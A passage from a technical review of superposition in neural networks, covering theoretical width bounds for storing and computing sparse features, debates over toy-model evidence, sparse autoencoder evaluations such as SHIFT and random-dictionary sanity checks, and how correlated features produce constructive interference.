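The width now grows in proportion to k instead of k². For a million features, a tolerance of 0.5 and a failure probability of 1%, the formula gives about 6,100 dimensions for k = 40, 61,000 for k = 400 and 306,000 for k = 2,000. Vompa's simulations, with up to 24 active features and 512 dimensions, agreed well with a normal approximation when failures were rare.

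The two results concern different questions, since a network whose directions satisfy Vompa's bound for most inputs may still fail on unusual combinations of features, which may matter. Vompa gives the example of "Christmas in July", which a network has to represent without the usual association between Christmas and December. Vompa also assumes uniformly random directions and calls the connection to language models speculative.

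### Decoders that use sparsity

A linear readout treats each feature separately. A decoder can do better by looking for a short list of features that together produce the activation. Compressed sensing, a branch of signal processing, studies when this works. One standard method, basis pursuit, picks the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that would produce the observed activation. With suitable feature directions, including random ones, it recovers every combination of k features exactly at a width of order k log(d/k).

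The following table compares how the three requirements grow for a million features. Its entries omit constants and the dependence on ε, so they show rates of growth, not the widths a network would need.

| k | Linear readout, every combination: k² ln d | Linear readout, a fixed combination: k ln d | Sparse optimisation, every combination: k ln(d/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,400 | 140 | 120 |
| 40 | 22,000 | 550 | 410 |
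| 400 | 2.2 million | 5,500 | 3,100 |
| 2,000 | 55 million | 28,000 | 12,000 |

When k rises from 40 to 400, the width required in the first column grows a hundredfold and the width in the last about eightfold. Above k ≈ 270, the first column exceeds a million, and giving every feature its own dimension would take fewer dimensions. Much of the gap between the first and last columns comes from requiring success on every combination, since the middle column also uses a linear readout. Sparse optimisation has a further advantage when graded values matter, because it recovers them exactly. The width needed for a linear readout grows as 1/ε², so reducing the tolerance ε from 0.5 to 0.05 multiplies it by a hundred.

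A network may be unable to run the better decoder, an iterative method that estimates the features, subtracts their contributions from the activation, and uses what is left to improve the estimates. Doing this directly for a million features would require a million intermediate values in each round, far more than a layer has neurons. A single layer also performs only one linear map and one nonlinearity. *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) proves that an encoder of this form, as used in standard sparse autoencoders, cannot match optimal sparse recovery in settings where compressed sensing succeeds.

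A deep network could spread the rounds over several layers. *On the Learn-to-Optimize Capabilities of Transformers in In-Context Sparse Recovery* (2024) proves that a transformer can implement an iterative algorithm of this kind, but in that setting the prompt supplies the measurements and the transformer infers a hidden sparse vector from them. The proof does not show that language models decode their own activations this way. Such decoding may also be unnecessary, since later layers can use a few features without recovering all the active ones.

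If models use such decoders, they could store features too densely for a standard sparse autoencoder to recover. Vompa tested autoencoders with several rounds of refinement on real activations. On an image model, sixteen rounds raised the explained variance from 70% to 76%. On the language model Qwen3-4B, the explained variance was already 99.9% and did not improve. Replacing the original activation with the reconstruction also damaged the model's predictions more after sixteen rounds. A different method, which picks one latent at a time and subtracts it, reduced that damage by more than half. Iteration can help, but the benefit depends on how the sizes of the feature values are distributed.

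### Computing new features

Stored features are useful only if later layers can compute with them. Elhage and colleagues proposed that networks also compute in superposition, performing more nonlinear operations than they have neurons. They trained a small network to output the absolute values of many sparse features. A separate circuit for each feature needs two neurons, because |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the trained network shared neurons between features. In one arrangement they traced, a neuron wrongly excited an unrelated output, a second neuron inhibited that output, and the output's ReLU removed any negative remainder.

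*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) gives a construction, with proven error bounds, for computing the AND of every pair among d on/off features when at most k are active. One neuron per pair would suffice, since ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) is 1 only when both features are on, but a thousand features would then require 499,500 neurons.

Their construction connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, including each feature with a small probability q, and gives the neuron a bias of −1. The neuron outputs 0 if at most one of its features is active, 1 if two are active, 2 if three are, and so on. The construction reads the AND of two features by averaging the outputs of all neurons connected to both. If both features are active, each of these neurons outputs at least 1.

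Errors come from other active features connected to the same neurons:

- If exactly one of the pair is active, a neuron fires by mistake when it is also connected to some other active feature. This has a probability of about kq, and the output is then at most k, so the average error is at most about k²q.
- If neither is active, a neuron fires only when it is connected to at least two other active features, and the error is at most about k³q².

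Hänni and colleagues set q to (log d)²/√m, which is small in a wide layer but still leaves enough neurons connected to each pair. The first error bound is then k²(log d)²/√m. Keeping this bound constant while k doubles requires sixteen times as many neurons. This may overstate the number of neurons needed, because a neuron that misfires usually outputs much less than k.

For a fixed k, the number of neurons required grows only as a power of log d, while the number of ANDs grows as d². But the power is high. Shi and colleagues point out that the bound contains (log₂ d)⁸, which is about 25 billion when d is a million. If the input features are also in superposition, the required width grows roughly as √d.

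Computation also makes the next layer denser. With 40 active features, 780 pairwise ANDs are true, and with 400, 79,800 are. A network that computed every pair would soon lose the sparsity it relied on, so it can compute only some of them. For circuits with many layers, Hänni and colleagues assume that at most k features are active at every stage. Their construction alternates layers that compute ANDs with layers that clean up accumulated errors, and it needs a width of order d^(2/3) · k², ignoring logarithms. Allowing ten times as many active features therefore requires a hundred times the width.

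Some evidence suggests that language models correct errors in a similar way. Hänni and colleagues mention experiments on GPT-2 small in which slightly changing an activation barely affected the output, though they regard this as weak evidence. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) cites later perturbation experiments that suggest that models correct specific features. Hänni and colleagues consider it an open question whether a significant fraction of features in real networks is sparse, and suggest that networks may partly use compositional representations with dense features.

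Li and colleagues give sharper estimates for the width of the stored vector alone, allowing a separate output unit for every AND. They assume random directions and a random set of k active features. For a million features, their formulas give roughly 7,200 to 11,200 dimensions when k = 40 and about 98,000 to 127,000 when k = 400, depending on how one sets the output thresholds and defines success. Requiring the expected number of errors to approach zero takes more width than requiring that an input probably has no errors, because one badly misread feature can spoil many of its ANDs, so rare failures raise the average considerably.

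### Why storing is cheaper than computing

The number of nearly orthogonal directions grows exponentially with a network's width, so a width of only about log d′ is enough to store d′ features when the number active at once is fixed. Computing the features takes a larger network, because its weights must also encode which functions to compute.

Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, make this precise with a counting argument. They consider an architecture that can compute any ordered list of d′ pairwise ANDs, given suitable parameters. Each list requires different parameters, and there are so many lists that specifying one takes on the order of d′ log d′ bits. A fixed number of layers with m × m weights, each stored with a fixed number of bits, holds on the order of m² bits, so the width m must be at least on the order of √(d′ log d′). A network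 of width m can therefore compute at most about m²/log m features. For a width of 4,096, that is on the order of a million, again omitting constants.

This limit applies to a family of possible tasks, and one particular task may need much less. For example, the construction by Hänni and colleagues makes about d²/2 ANDs available with far fewer than d neurons. Its task is the same every time, so its weights do not have to encode a choice among lists. The person reading the network makes that choice by deciding which neurons to average.

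Adler and Shavit also construct a network that comes close to their limit, using about √d′ · log d′ neurons when at most two input features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the number of neurons by a factor of order k · 2ᵏ · log d. Since k · 2ᵏ is about 10,000 for k = 10 and 44 trillion for k = 40, the construction is useless for dense inputs. The construction by Hänni and colleagues depends much less strongly on k, but some restriction on density is probably unavoidable. Adler and Shavit note that computing pairwise ANDs in one layer with even modest superposition, and with no limit on the number of active inputs, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, a standard hypothesis about how fast algorithms can find two orthogonal vectors in a list.

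### Whether trained networks compute in superposition

A construction shows that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. The main test case comes from *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which introduced a 50-neuron network trained to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse inputs. Fixed random directions embedded the inputs in a residual stream of width 1,000, and the target was x + ReLU(x) for each input x. An obvious solution is to compute the ReLU perfectly for 50 inputs and not at all for the other 50. The trained network achieved a lower loss than this solution, which suggested that it was computing more ReLUs than it had neurons. The paper presented this interpretation cautiously, because the solutions seemed to depend less on sparsity than one would expect.

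Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, found a different explanation. Random directions in 1,000 dimensions overlap by about 0.03, so the residual connection leaked a little of each input into the outputs for the others. This made the task equivalent to fitting

y = ReLU(x) + Mx,

where M is a table of small mixing weights. The network could lower its loss by fitting the linear term Mx without computing any additional ReLUs. When Bhagat and colleagues set M to zero, the advantage over the obvious solution disappeared for sparse inputs. With random M, the loss fell as the mixing weights grew to about 0.03. When they took a network trained with mixing and continued its training without it, the loss immediately returned to the level of the obvious solution. They could not fully explain the trained weights, since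 a solution built by hand from M reproduced the general pattern but not the full reduction in loss.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Compressed Computation under L^4 Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, then removed the residual connection, which left no mixing term for the network to use. Heimersheim also co-wrote the earlier critique. With the usual squared error, the network again handled half the inputs and ignored the rest. With the fourth power of the error, it handled all 100 about equally well, and the obvious solution had 28 times its loss. The fourth power gives large errors much more weight, so ignoring an input raises the loss sharply. Every exponent above 2 that they tried had a similar effect.

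The learned mechanism resembles the random-subset construction. Each input activates its own combination of 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron is activated by 10 to 12 inputs. To test whether these combinations identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved the activity caused by one input onto the neurons that another input activates. The strongest output then matched the second input in every case. The network also reduced its outputs to about 81% of their correct values, which limited the interference on inactive outputs.

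This is good evidence that training can produce computation in superposition, but the conditions favoured it. Training used a fourth-power loss, which is unusual for language models, and each input was active with probability 0.02, so only two were active on average. Other tasks lead to other solutions. Adler and Shavit report that one of their techniques, which routes inputs through shared channels for particular outputs, also emerged in small trained networks. But *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained networks on the pairwise AND task and found dense circuits instead of sparsely connected ones.

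Finding a computed feature in a network's activations does not show that the network uses it. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs linearly readable, so a probe can find an AND that the model never uses.

When Bhagat and colleagues trained the network with p at about 0.2 or more, so that at least 20 of the 100 inputs were active on average, it no longer spread its neurons over all the inputs. It typically gave about half of the inputs one neuron each and approximated the others with a constant offset.

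## The view that sparse linear directions are enough

Superposition works well when few features are active at once, and proponents of the view that sparse directions are enough think this is normally true of language models. Bricken and colleagues describe a network that uses superposition as a "noisy simulation" of a much larger and sparser one.

### Why features would be rare and linear

The argument from rarity is mainly about text. A language model has to represent information about tax law, Portuguese verb endings, football transfers and protein names, but most sentences involve none of them. Garg and colleagues similarly assume that a piece of text expresses only a small fraction of possible concepts. Bricken and colleagues add that the features researchers had identified in language models seemed highly sparse.

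A few words are common, and most are rare. *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) reports that a token's frequency is roughly inversely proportional to its rank. If a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens followed this rule exactly, the most common token would make up about 9% of text, only eight tokens would exceed 1%, and the 10,000th most common would appear about once in every 114,000 tokens.

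The sparsity argument fits grammar, position and language less well, because they apply to almost every token. Even when each feature is rare, a model that represents enough of them still has many active at once.

The case for representing features as directions starts from how networks compute. A typical layer applies a linear map followed by a simple nonlinearity. Elhage and colleagues, quoted by Garg and colleagues, argue that a neuron can therefore use its incoming weights to pick out a linearly represented feature and respond to it in one step. A feature in another format would need more computation first. The number of features a layer can store as directions also grows exponentially with its width, if the number active at once is fixed.

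Supporters can also point to the Othello network, which Bricken and colleagues highlight. It seemed to be an exception until researchers redefined the feature. This precedent is useful, but it also makes the general claim harder to refute, because anyone who fails to find a direction may have been looking for the wrong feature.

### Interpretable dictionaries

If sparse linear directions are enough, a sparse autoencoder should be able to recover many of a model's features. Bricken and colleagues consider a dictionary good if people can say what activates each latent, the latent's effects on later computation fit that description, and the latents together explain much of what the layer does. The autoencoder is trained only on activations, so the latents' effects on the model's output provide a separate check.

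Anthropic later trained dictionaries of up to 33.5 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet. Shi and colleagues report that these included latents for code vulnerabilities, sycophancy and deception, and that fixing selected latents at chosen values changed the model's output in ways that matched the latents' descriptions. However, the published examples were selected successes, and the researchers tuned the strength of each intervention by hand. They also expected the dictionaries to fall orders of magnitude short of a full list of the model's features.

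In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) compared autoencoder latents with neurons in Pythia-70M, a language model with 70 million parameters. Human raters gave random latents an average interpretability score of 52.8 out of 100 and random neurons 32.6. Latents also explained more compactly how the model chooses between singular and plural verbs. Fewer than 100 components explained most of its performance on this task, while explaining half took about 1,500 neurons. The comparison somewhat favours the latents, because the components included error terms, the parts of activations that the autoencoders failed to reconstruct.

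### An edit that works

The same study used latents to correct a biased classifier, which is stronger evidence than a high interpretability score. The classifier read Pythia-70M's activations on short biographies and had to tell professors from nurses. Its training set contained only male professors and female nurses, so gender predicted the answer perfectly. Marks and colleagues then applied a method they call SHIFT:

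1. They estimated how much each latent affected the classifier's output and kept the 67 with the largest effects.
2. They inspected the text that activated each of these latents and judged 55 of them irrelevant to profession. Many responded to gendered pronouns or names.
3. They ablated those 55 latents, meaning that they set them to zero.
4. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier on the same biased biographies with the latents still ablated.

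The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among these four groups. The gender column shows how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, which would be 50% for a classifier that did not use gender.

| Classifier | Profession (%) | Gender (%) | Worst group (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 |
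| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 |
| 55 latents chosen using balanced data | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 |

The improvement depended on which latents they removed. Shi and colleagues report a control from the 2025 version of the study, in which ablating the same number of random latents left worst-group accuracy at 24.4%. In the larger model Gemma-2-2B, ablating the chosen latents raised worst-group accuracy from 18.2% to 50.0%, while ablating random ones left it at 18.0%. The comparison with neurons is less well controlled because Marks and colleagues set the neurons to their average values instead of zero.

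Much of the effect came from individual words. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios* reports that worst-group accuracy reaches only 58.5% if SHIFT leaves in place the latents of the embedding, the model's initial representation of each token. Deleting gendered pronouns and titles before training gives 89.2%, though for a classifier that reads an earlier layer. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (2024) reports that ablating embedding latents alone raised overall accuracy from 59% to 86%, close to the 88% from using all the autoencoders. But a single autoencoder of a newer type, trained on a later layer, reached 90%, so the edit does not have to target individual words.

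*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) extended the test to Gemma-2-9B and brought the gender score close to 50% with a different way of choosing latents. These results all concern one dataset and one unwanted cue, and a person had to recognise that gender was irrelevant to the task. SHIFT is good evidence that some latents isolate information well enough for a precise edit. However, gendered words are the kind of feature that fits this view best, since they are discrete and absent from most tokens.

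### The scaling argument

Language models predict text better as they get larger, and Liu and colleagues argue that superposition helps explain how quickly they improve with size. They trained a version of the toy autoencoder on features of varying frequency and controlled the amount of superposition with weight decay, a training setting that shrinks weights.

With little superposition, the loss depended on the total frequency of the features that the network left out. If frequencies fall with rank as 1/rank^α, with α above 1, the loss falls with width m roughly as 1/m^(α−1). This decline is very slow for word-like frequencies, where α is close to 1. With strong superposition, every feature had a direction and the loss came from overlaps between directions. The average squared overlap falls as 1/m, so the loss also fell as about 1/m for a wide range of frequency distributions. At the same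 width, networks with more superposition had a lower loss.

Liu and colleagues then fitted the losses of four families of language models, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, to

loss = C/m^a + constant,

where the constant covers everything that does not depend on model size, including the inherent unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width would thus remove about 47% of the first term, close to the 50% that an exponent of 1 predicts.

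Liu and colleagues' evidence bears only indirectly on features inside the model, because they treated tokens as the features and examined only the language-model head, the final matrix that turns an activation into a score for each token. The head has a direction for each of tens of thousands of tokens but at most a few thousand dimensions, so the directions have to overlap. Their average squared overlap was roughly 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, as it would be for random directions. Tokens are also unusually sparse features, because only one comes next at each position. Wider models tend to be deeper too, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that some of the improvement in loss must come from better processing in the layers. They argue that this part of the loss would shrink at a similar rate, which would make the two causes hard to separate.

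### Replies on dense and curved features

A few dense features don't refute this view, although a large number of independent ones would be a problem for it. In the toy model, a few frequent, important features get their own dimensions while the rarer ones share the rest. Similarly, in Liu and colleagues' networks, the most frequent features had the longest directions and relatively small overlaps, even under strong superposition.

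Sparse autoencoders are a poor tool for counting dense features. Shi and colleagues point out that leaving a frequently active feature out of the dictionary can give a lower training loss than including it, because the sparsity penalty applies every time a latent is active. A dictionary with few dense latents is therefore weak evidence that the model has few dense features.

On the sparse linear view, each point on a curve can count as a sparse feature. A circle for the days of the week becomes seven features whose directions happen to lie in a plane. A continuous quantity can be divided into short intervals, each with its own feature. For example, 32 evenly spaced directions of length 1 come within 0.1 of every point on a circle of radius 1. This adds features, but only one or two of them need to be active at a time, and superposition can accommodate many features when few are active at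 once.

A circular feature can also be consistent with linearity, even though it contradicts the separate assumption that every feature is a single direction. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) explain in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* that an invertible linear map turns planes into planes, just as it turns lines into lines.

Any smooth curve can be divided into points, whatever the network does with it, so a good fit does not show that the network treats the points as separate features. The arrangement of the points also needs explaining. Neighbouring directions among the 32 have an inner product of 0.98, which would cause severe interference if the network had to tell them apart as unrelated features. On a circle, this overlap indicates which values are close to each other.

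### Testing dictionaries against random ones

A latent can be easy to interpret even if the model doesn't use it. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment on BERT, an older language model, in which annotators looked for a common pattern in the sentences that most strongly activated a given direction. The annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets from individual coordinates and 82% of the sets from random directions, compared with 14% of random sets of sentences. People can evidently find meaning even in directions chosen at random.

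Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether the usual measures of dictionary quality have a similar weakness. They began with artificial activations that fit the sparse linear account exactly, built from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions with 20 active on average. They gave each autoencoder the correct number of latents and average sparsity. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four types of autoencoder explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the true directions. The fourth, which keeps a fixed number of latents active on every input, recovered 99.9%. When frequencies varied widely, as they do in language, the first three recovered 7 to 9% and the fourth 43%. The recovered features were mostly the most frequent ones.

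A dictionary can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well without finding the features that produced them. The test was demanding, though, because typical interference is about 0.45 with 20 active features in 100 dimensions, compared with 0.10 with 40 active features in 4,096 dimensions.

On real activations nobody knows the true features, so Korznikov and colleagues used a control. They trained autoencoders on a middle layer of Gemma-2-2B in the usual way, and trained others with part of the dictionary held at or near random values:

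- One version kept every latent's direction close to a random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. It explained 79% of the variance, compared with 85% for a normal autoencoder. A language model that saw only descriptions of the latents predicted when they would be active with 88% accuracy, compared with 90%. On a test of causal editing, such as making the model place Paris in Japan without changing the language it associates with Paris, this version scored 0.73 and the normal one 0.72.
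- Another version fixed the directions completely. It explained only 58% of the variance and scored about 0.6 on causal editing. It still matched a normal autoencoder in one comparison of how well the best single latent identified a labelled concept. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with a concept by chance.
- A third version fixed the encoder weights, which largely determine the inputs that activate each latent. It explained 60% of the variance, and only about 30% of its latents had descriptions that predicted their activity with more than 70% accuracy.

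The closest matches come mainly from the first version, whose directions are only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any one direction perpendicular to that start. Two random directions in this layer typically have a similarity of about 0.02. Training could therefore still move each latent much closer to a useful direction. In the first two versions, it could also adjust the encoder freely.

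Other tests separate trained dictionaries from random ones more clearly. Shi and colleagues cite a study of the circuit that GPT-2 small uses to identify who receives an object in a sentence. In that study, a dictionary with fixed random directions gave markedly worse control than trained dictionaries. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of current evaluations, not of sparse autoencoders in general. High scores on current evaluations are therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the model's own features, and so weak evidence that sparse linear directions are enough.

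### The weak claim and the strong claim

There is much better evidence that many features are linear than that all of them are. For example, Shi and colleagues report that in a transformer trained on chess games, linear classifiers trained on labelled positions recovered properties of the board with a score of 0.98 out of 1. The best sparse dictionaries scored 0.48 when a single latent had to identify each property, and dictionaries trained on a transformer with random weights scored 0.11. The dictionaries recovered some of the network's learned linear representations of the board, but many that a linear classifier could use had no good counterpart among the latents.

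Yao and colleagues stress that "linear" covers several claims. A successful classifier shows that one can read a property with a weighted sum, and a successful edit shows that moving the activation along some direction changes the model's behaviour. Neither result shows that the whole activation is a sum of feature directions, as the superposition account says. Even if it is, the sum need not be sparse. The view that sparse linear directions are enough requires all of these claims to hold for nearly everything the model represents.

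Bricken and colleagues were more cautious, taking no position on whether models are really composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did find similar features in different models, which suggested to them that features are more than an artefact of one model.

The strong claim also requires a dictionary that leaves little out. The autoencoders in Marks and colleagues' study left 1 to 15% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer and component, and removing the error terms from the residual stream severely disrupted the model. The unexplained part may be more rare directions that a larger dictionary would find, but it could equally contain dense or curved structure.

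## The view that features are linear but correlated and often dense

The linear representation hypothesis does not require features to be rare or independent, and many features of ordinary text are common or tend to occur together. For example, a page that mentions Christmas is more likely than most to mention December. One can therefore still treat a representation as a sum of feature directions, without assuming that features are rare or independent, and ask how a network should arrange features that tend to appear together.

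Elhage and colleagues had already tested this in small networks. When there was enough room, correlated features received orthogonal directions. With less room their directions lay close together, and with less still they merged into one. Features that were never active together tended to receive opposite directions. In one experiment, a network had to represent three pairs of features in two dimensions. The two features in each pair were always active together, but their values were unrelated. When the features were very sparse, they formed a hexagon in which the members of each pair were neighbours. As the features became denser, each pair collapsed into a single direction, until the network behaved like principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method that keeps only the directions along which the data vary most.

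Elhage and colleagues attributed overlap between correlated features to a shortage of dimensions. Prieto and colleagues argue that overlap can also be an efficient way to reconstruct those features.

### How interference adds to the signal

Suppose two features always have the same value, and a layer of width 1 represents both with the direction 0.71, or 1/√2. When both features have the value 1, the activation is 1.41 and the readout for each is 0.71 × 1.41 = 1, which is correct. Half of that readout is the feature's own signal, ‖w₁‖²f₁ = 0.5, and the rest is interference from the other feature. If the two directions were opposite, the features would cancel every time they appeared.

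The general result concerns an autoencoder without a ReLU, f̂ = WᵀWf + b. Under squared error, the best choice of WᵀW is a projection onto the first m principal components of the data. A projection leaves any vector inside that m-dimensional subspace unchanged and removes everything outside it. The bias takes care of the averages, so let each fᵢ stand for a feature's distance from its mean. If the covariance matrix, the table of how the features vary together, has rank at most m, all the variation lies inside the subspace and the projection returns f exactly. For feature i this means

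‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ ⟨wᵢ, wⱼ⟩ fⱼ = fᵢ.

The sum is the interference, so

interference on feature i = (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ.

In a projection, ‖wᵢ‖² is never more than 1, so the interference never has the opposite sign to the feature's value. It equals the difference between the feature's value and the signal, which in the example is (1 − 0.5) × 1 = 0.5.

The covariance of real data is only approximately low-rank, so some variation falls outside the subspace. The interference then becomes (1 − ‖wᵢ‖²)fᵢ − εᵢ, where εᵢ is the reconstruction error. This error can make an absent feature appear slightly present, but a ReLU with a negative bias can remove much of this effect. A network can therefore use helpful interference while filtering out harmful interference.

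Prieto and colleagues call a feature *linearly superposed* if it belongs to a set in superposition and some linear decoder recovers it to within the stated tolerance. They call it *non-linearly superposed* if only a nonlinear decoder can recover it that accurately. Two rare, independent features in an antipodal pair are in non-linear superposition, because a linear readout explains only half of their variance. The two features that always occur together are in linear superposition.

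The rank condition implies that linear superposition, in its exact form, stores at most m independently varying quantities, where m is the number of dimensions in the layer. It still makes more than m named properties readable, but one could object that two features that never differ are really one feature. Whether they count as separate features depends on whether the model's computation ever requires distinguishing them.

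### When merging beats filtering

Most related features occur together only some of the time. Suppose two on/off features are each on with probability p, and both are on with probability c. If they share one direction, as above, the readouts are correct when both features are on or both are off. When only one is on, both readouts are 0.5, which gives an expected squared error of p − c. If the features instead have opposite directions with a ReLU, the readouts are wrong only when both features are on, which gives an expected squared error of 2c. Merging is therefore better when c is greater than p/3, meaning that when one feature is on, the other is also on more than a third of the time.

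This holds however rare the features are. For independent features c is p², and the condition becomes p > 1/3, the cut-off from the earlier comparison of merged and antipodal codes. For correlated features merging can win at p = 0.001. (The calculation leaves out biases, which move the cut-off only slightly when features are rare.)

Weight decay, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, also favours merging. To filter interference with a ReLU, a network needs a direction of length about 1 for each feature it represents, so the squared weights add up to about d if it represents all d features. For a projection onto m dimensions, they add up to exactly m. With 10,000 features and a width of 200, the sum is about 10,000 for filtering and 200 for the projection. A narrower layer increases this difference and also makes filtering harder, because more features have to share each dimension.

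Weight decay has a different effect when features are independent. The toy model that Liu and colleagues used still represented nearly every feature under a small penalty, but only about as many features as it had dimensions under a large one. Independent features have no shared variation to exploit, so dropping some of them is the obvious way to reduce the penalty.

Constructive interference also complicates two common measurements. Elhage and colleagues used the sum of the squared weights as a rough count of the features a network represents. For a projection, this sum equals the width, no matter how many properties can be read from the projection. The second measurement, feature capacity, is the same for a merged pair of features as for an antipodal pair, although the two arrangements suit opposite kinds of data.

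### Twelve features arranged like months

Prieto and colleagues first tested these ideas on 12 artificial on/off features with cyclic correlations. For each sample, they picked a point on a circle of twelve "months" and switched features on at random, with a probability that fell with distance from that point. At the default settings they list, about 4.3 of the 12 features are on at once and each is on in about 36% of samples, so the features are dense. Neighbours often occur together, but features on opposite sides of the circle are both on in only about 0.5% of samples, compared with the 13% expected if they were independent.

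An autoencoder without a ReLU learned the PCA solution at every width, with the features arranged in a circle. With a ReLU, the autoencoder learned much the same arrangement when the layer was narrow, but at widths from 6 to 10 it formed antipodal pairs. Six dimensions are just enough to give each of the six opposite pairs its own dimension, and opposite features can share one well because they are rarely active together. At width 12 every feature had an orthogonal direction, and the weights showed no trace of the circle.

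The antipodal pairs are as informative as the circle. In the earlier toy models, independent on/off features with p = 0.36 were too dense for a simple ReLU readout to benefit from pairing them. Here, features of the same density can share a dimension with very few errors because they exclude each other. So how often features are active together can matter more than how often each is active.

### Ten thousand words from Wikipedia

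Experiments with artificial features don't show whether real text has enough shared structure for constructive interference to matter. To test this, Prieto and colleagues built a dataset called Bag-of-Words Superposition from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. For each block of 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs, they recorded which of the 10,000 most frequent words appeared, excluding common function words. Each word is an on/off feature, so the true features are known, but their correlations come from real writing. They used about 1.6 million of these word lists to train the same tied ReLU autoencoder that Elhage and colleagues used.

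At a width of 200, words with related meanings had similar directions. Verbs, proper names and sports terms formed visible clusters, and a science cluster contained smaller groups for medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology. The clusters were weaker at a width of 800 but returned when training included weight decay, as the argument about squared weights predicts. The standard toy models, in which features spread apart, would not produce these clusters.

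Words can cluster by meaning even when the network represents them poorly, as did those for which the autoencoder explained less than 30% of the variance. A network can place a rare word near the words it usually appears with, and so predict when it is likely to appear, without being able to recover whether it did.

The feature for the word "Beatles" is an example of constructive interference. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the autoencoder recovered almost nothing of it. On real passages, the autoencoder explained more than half of the variance of "Beatles" and of the band members' surnames. In 81% of the validation samples that contained "Beatles", the other words brought its readout closer to the correct value. When similar words appeared without "Beatles", the negative bias and ReLU suppressed the false positive. "Christmas" had a readout of only 0.2 on its own, and words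 such as "December" raised it in 81% of samples. For "mbar", a unit of air pressure, terms such as "barometric" improved the readout in every sample.

These examples show that the mechanism operates, but not how much of the representation depends on it. Prieto and colleagues give a rough measure for the network of width 800, counting a word as recovered if a decoder explains at least half of its variance:

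| Group of words | Number |
|---|---|
| In linear superposition (the most frequent words) | 522 |
| In non-linear superposition | 4,073 |
| Remaining words, which presumably missed the threshold | 5,405 |

The 522 linearly readable words are fewer than the dimensions, so the network could in principle have given each word its own dimension. Their number is therefore not itself evidence that constructive interference let the network store more. The 4,073 words that need a nonlinear readout outnumber the dimensions five to one, so the ReLU is still the main reason this network can fit many features into few dimensions, as in the standard account. Correlation can still help with the words that need a nonlinear readout, since one feature can benefit from both mechanisms, as the "Beatles" example shows.

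The balance between the mechanisms changes with layer width, word frequency and passage length. As the layer widened, the month words became nearly orthogonal, while the rarer Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered arrangement. Longer passages contain more of the 10,000 words, so more features are active at once, but fewer principal components explain 95% of the variance in the data. A linear probe could also reproduce a larger share of the autoencoder's output for these longer passages. Denser inputs are not necessarily harder to represent if the added features are predictable from one another.

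This is the word experiments' most direct evidence for the claim about density, but it is incomplete because Prieto and colleagues removed function words such as "the" and "of", which are the densest features in the text. Their results are much stronger evidence about correlated features than about features that are nearly always on.

### Consequences for sparse autoencoders

If related features overlap because the overlap is useful, a list of separate directions omits information about how the features relate. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish *incidental interference*, where unrelated features share dimensions to save space, from *structural interference*, where features share dimensions because they are related. An analyst would want to undo only the incidental kind, but sparse decomposition does not distinguish the two. *SAE feature geometry is outside the superposition hypothesis*, a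 forum post, argues that even perfect reconstruction and perfectly described latents would not fully explain an activation space, because the placement of the directions also carries information.

A method that looks for independent, nearly orthogonal features may therefore separate features that the model has merged. Shi and colleagues note that it could also count the merging as a failure. For example, separate latents for "December" and "Christmas" might match the words better than they match the network, which recovers part of "Christmas" from "December".

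Correlation also makes the dictionary harder to find. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that strong contextual correlations in language-model activations produce heavily overlapping dictionaries, which violate the conditions that guarantee sparse recovery. An autoencoder with the usual sparsity penalty had about 22 active latents per token and underestimated their values by about 25%. Adding a penalty on squared values stabilised training but left more than 200 latents active.

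Sparse autoencoders can also make the opposite mistake of merging features that the model keeps apart. In *Feature Hedging*, Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) trained an autoencoder with one latent on two features with orthogonal directions, one of which appeared only when the other did. The latent's direction mixed the two, with about a quarter as much of the dependent feature as of the main one. Mixing them lowers the reconstruction error for the same reason that merging does in the toy models. When the features were merely correlated and the dictionary had enough latents for both, training recovered the true directions. In a test on Gemma-2-2B, Chanin and colleagues found much less mixing in wider dictionaries, but some remained even with 65,536 latents.

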